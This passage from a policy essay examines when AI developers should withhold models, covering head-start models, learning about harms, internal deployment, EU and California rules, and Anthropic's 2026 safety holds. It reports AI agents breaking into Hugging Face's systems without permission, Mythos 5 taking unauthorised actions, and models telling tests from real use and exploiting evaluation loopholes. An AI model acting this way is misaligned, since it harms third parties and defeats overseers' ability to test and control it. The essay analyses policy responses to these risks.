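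Commey compares policies that apply worldwide. By the same reasoning, withholding a product from one region does worse, because it deprives the region's law-abiding defenders of the product without delaying attackers abroad.

### Giving defenders a head start

Trusted access can give defenders a head start, which succeeds if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of this as

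*[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]*

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, *λ* is the adversaries' substitute rate, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years.

In the baseline, defenders need about five months on average (*μ* = 2.5), and a four-month head start succeeds about half the time. A one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time and an unlimited one only 72%, because after a year the adversaries who were going to beat the defenders have already done so. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, even a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. How quickly defenders can fix their systems matters most, and a developer could speed this up by paying for patches or offering support.

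Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with built-in safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start before publishing in 31.3%, keeping permanent control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Experts can remove safeguards from published weights, but the safeguards can still help by deterring casual misusers.

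Those percentages depend on the range of assumptions Commey allowed, so they are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range and in 32.3% with a wider one. The more useful result is how much the percentage varies with casual misuse. Permanent control was best in only 2.5% of cases when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore try hard to estimate how many new misusers the release would create.

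### What people learn while they wait

Withholding a product could also reduce harm if people use the time to find out how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can adopt a very productive new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, but an industry that has adopted the technology may not be able to go back. Early adoption therefore risks damage that slower adoption would have avoided.

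In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt a new technology gradually, slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because each improvement also makes a disaster worse. Companies left to themselves adopt at the wrong pace because they do not bear all of the damage.

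Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that this kind of conclusion depends on how regulators learn. If they learn mainly by observing AI in use, delaying its use also delays the evidence. Faster adoption would then generally be better, because regulators could discover harms and respond sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper, gives worker replacement as an example of a harm that is hard to judge before a product is in use. It adds that the argument is weaker if nobody can reverse the rollout.

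An example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw. If everyone used it for a year, it would bring €10 million in benefits, but it would also do €100 million of harm if it had the flaw. If a tenth of the population used it, the benefits and any harm would be a tenth as large. After the first year, the product is worth another €50 million if it is known to be sound, and the developer withdraws it if it is known to be flawed.

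| How people learn about the flaw | Release to everyone (€ million) | Release to a tenth (€ million) | Hold back until people know (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone reveals it | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| Only use reveals it | 30 | 39 | 0 |
| Only use reveals it, and any release does €300 million of harm if the product is flawed | −10 | −19 | 0 |

If a flaw will be found over time without anyone using the product, perhaps because laboratory tests improve, withholding the product is best. If the flaw will be found only through use, withholding gains nothing, and a limited release is best because developers learn as much from it as from a full release, at a tenth of the risk. Withholding is also best if even a small release could do irreversible damage, as publishing the weights of a dangerous model might.

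AI developers can learn a good deal before release, but perhaps less than they used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. This supports applying Gans's argument to products that a company can switch off, and being cautious with those it cannot. Trusted access comes closest to releasing a product to a tenth of the population, but selected professionals' use of it will not show how malicious users behave.

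When a company withholds a product because of legal doubt, it learns about the law. Google and Meta, for example, learned what privacy regulators wanted, not whether their models were dangerous. A regional delay could in principle still be useful, because Europeans could first see what went wrong in the United States, much as European cardiologists seem to have waited for American trials. But there is little sign that faults found by American users changed what Google or Meta released in Europe.

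### Models kept from the market but used inside the company

A company that keeps a model from the public can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. In that case, withholding the product removes the public's exposure to it but not the risks of internal deployment.

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, identified an internal-only research model as the main cause. According to Commey, OpenAI was testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards when AI agents worked together without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody outside OpenAI could buy that model, so no rule about product launches would have prevented the break-in.

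*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company was deliberately running the models in these incidents without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

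The EU AI Act covers internal deployment only in part. It does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. According to its preamble, the duties for general-purpose models should also not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a laboratory whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its chatbot, because that work may well be essential to the product. Once a model in the act's top tier is on the market, its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development.

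Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to protect its weights from theft, including by insiders. They also report to the EU's AI Office on each top-tier model, and the report should describe how they have used the model, including to develop other models. But the report is tied to the model's launch, so a developer that never puts a model on the EU market may never have to file one. Withholding a product in Europe can therefore also keep information from the regulator.

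California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of this internal risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can read the framework but not the assessments.

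SB 53 does not let California stop a company from using a model internally. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would impose federal duties similar to SB 53's, including reports on internal use. Elsewhere the safeguards are mostly voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

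Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the rules to go further by requiring companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He also wants the government to be able to block internal use as well as public release, under a defined procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland, who forecasts AI development, supports the power to block but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because people know so little about measuring these risks.

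Internal use also affects how soon the next dangerous model arrives. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that withholds its best model from customers but gives it to its own researchers delays public access without slowing its own progress, and may widen its lead over companies with weaker tools.

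### Holds made for safety

Developers do sometimes withhold a model because of its abilities, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months. Anthropic released a safeguarded version of Mythos's successor to the public on 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, so the four months probably include time before April.

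The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first refused to publish in full because of possible misuse. OpenAI released the largest version 264 days later. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, recalls wondering at the time whether withholding it was meaningful. Anthropic had a much stronger reason to wait with Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, than OpenAI had with GPT-2, which could produce passable paragraphs.

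Nobody outside the company can yet say how much harm the Mythos restriction prevented. By Commey's reasoning, the length of the head start matters less than how many systems the chosen partners secured during it. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-discovered vulnerabilities to the people who can fix them, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly those people fix them. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a restriction gives defenders a head start or gives favoured customers privileged access.

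Anthropic announced further holds on 30 November 2026, but news reports disagreed about what it was holding back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) referred to the release in its headline but to training in the article.

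Both versions are partly right, because Amodei's essay describes a six-week pause in training and a separate pause in releases with no fixed length. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to the release but quotes the passages that distinguish the two pauses.

| What Anthropic held back | Length | Stated purpose |
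|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protect model weights and improve alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve | Bring safeguards up to the level that more capable models require |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | No date given | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |

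Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay. He also says Anthropic's lead over its American rivals is rarely more than a few months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Unlike the European delays, these holds apply everywhere, and the company says it will end them when its protections improve rather than when a regulator answers a question.

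The security work could reduce harm more than the delay itself. In Commey's model, adversaries can get a model by several routes, including theft, and the rates for these routes add up. If theft accounted for 0.25 of the adversaries' total rate of 0.95, eliminating it would cut their chance of having a substitute after a year from 61% to 50%, without taking the model away from any defenders.

Critics doubt that the training delay will slow dangerous capabilities by much. Lifland estimates that it pushes them back by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a trial 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. He estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay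 the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay it by about two months. All of these estimates come from his group's forecasting model and have wide margins of error.

Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. They disagree partly about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no single company's delay could be enough.

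A company can also profit from caution. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income and its hold over customers, whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a developer may restrict a model more than is best for society. A developer may also restrict a model too little, publishing the weights to win market share while other people bear the harm from misuse. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the preceding weekend, so investors may have been responding to those, but the announcement evidently did not alarm them.

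Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to end a hold. It has given outside evaluators, including METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, employee-like access to its models. They can check whether the company is using the extra weeks as it promised, which no outsider could do when Meta or Google held a product back from Europe. But Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and no law yet requires its competitors to do the same.
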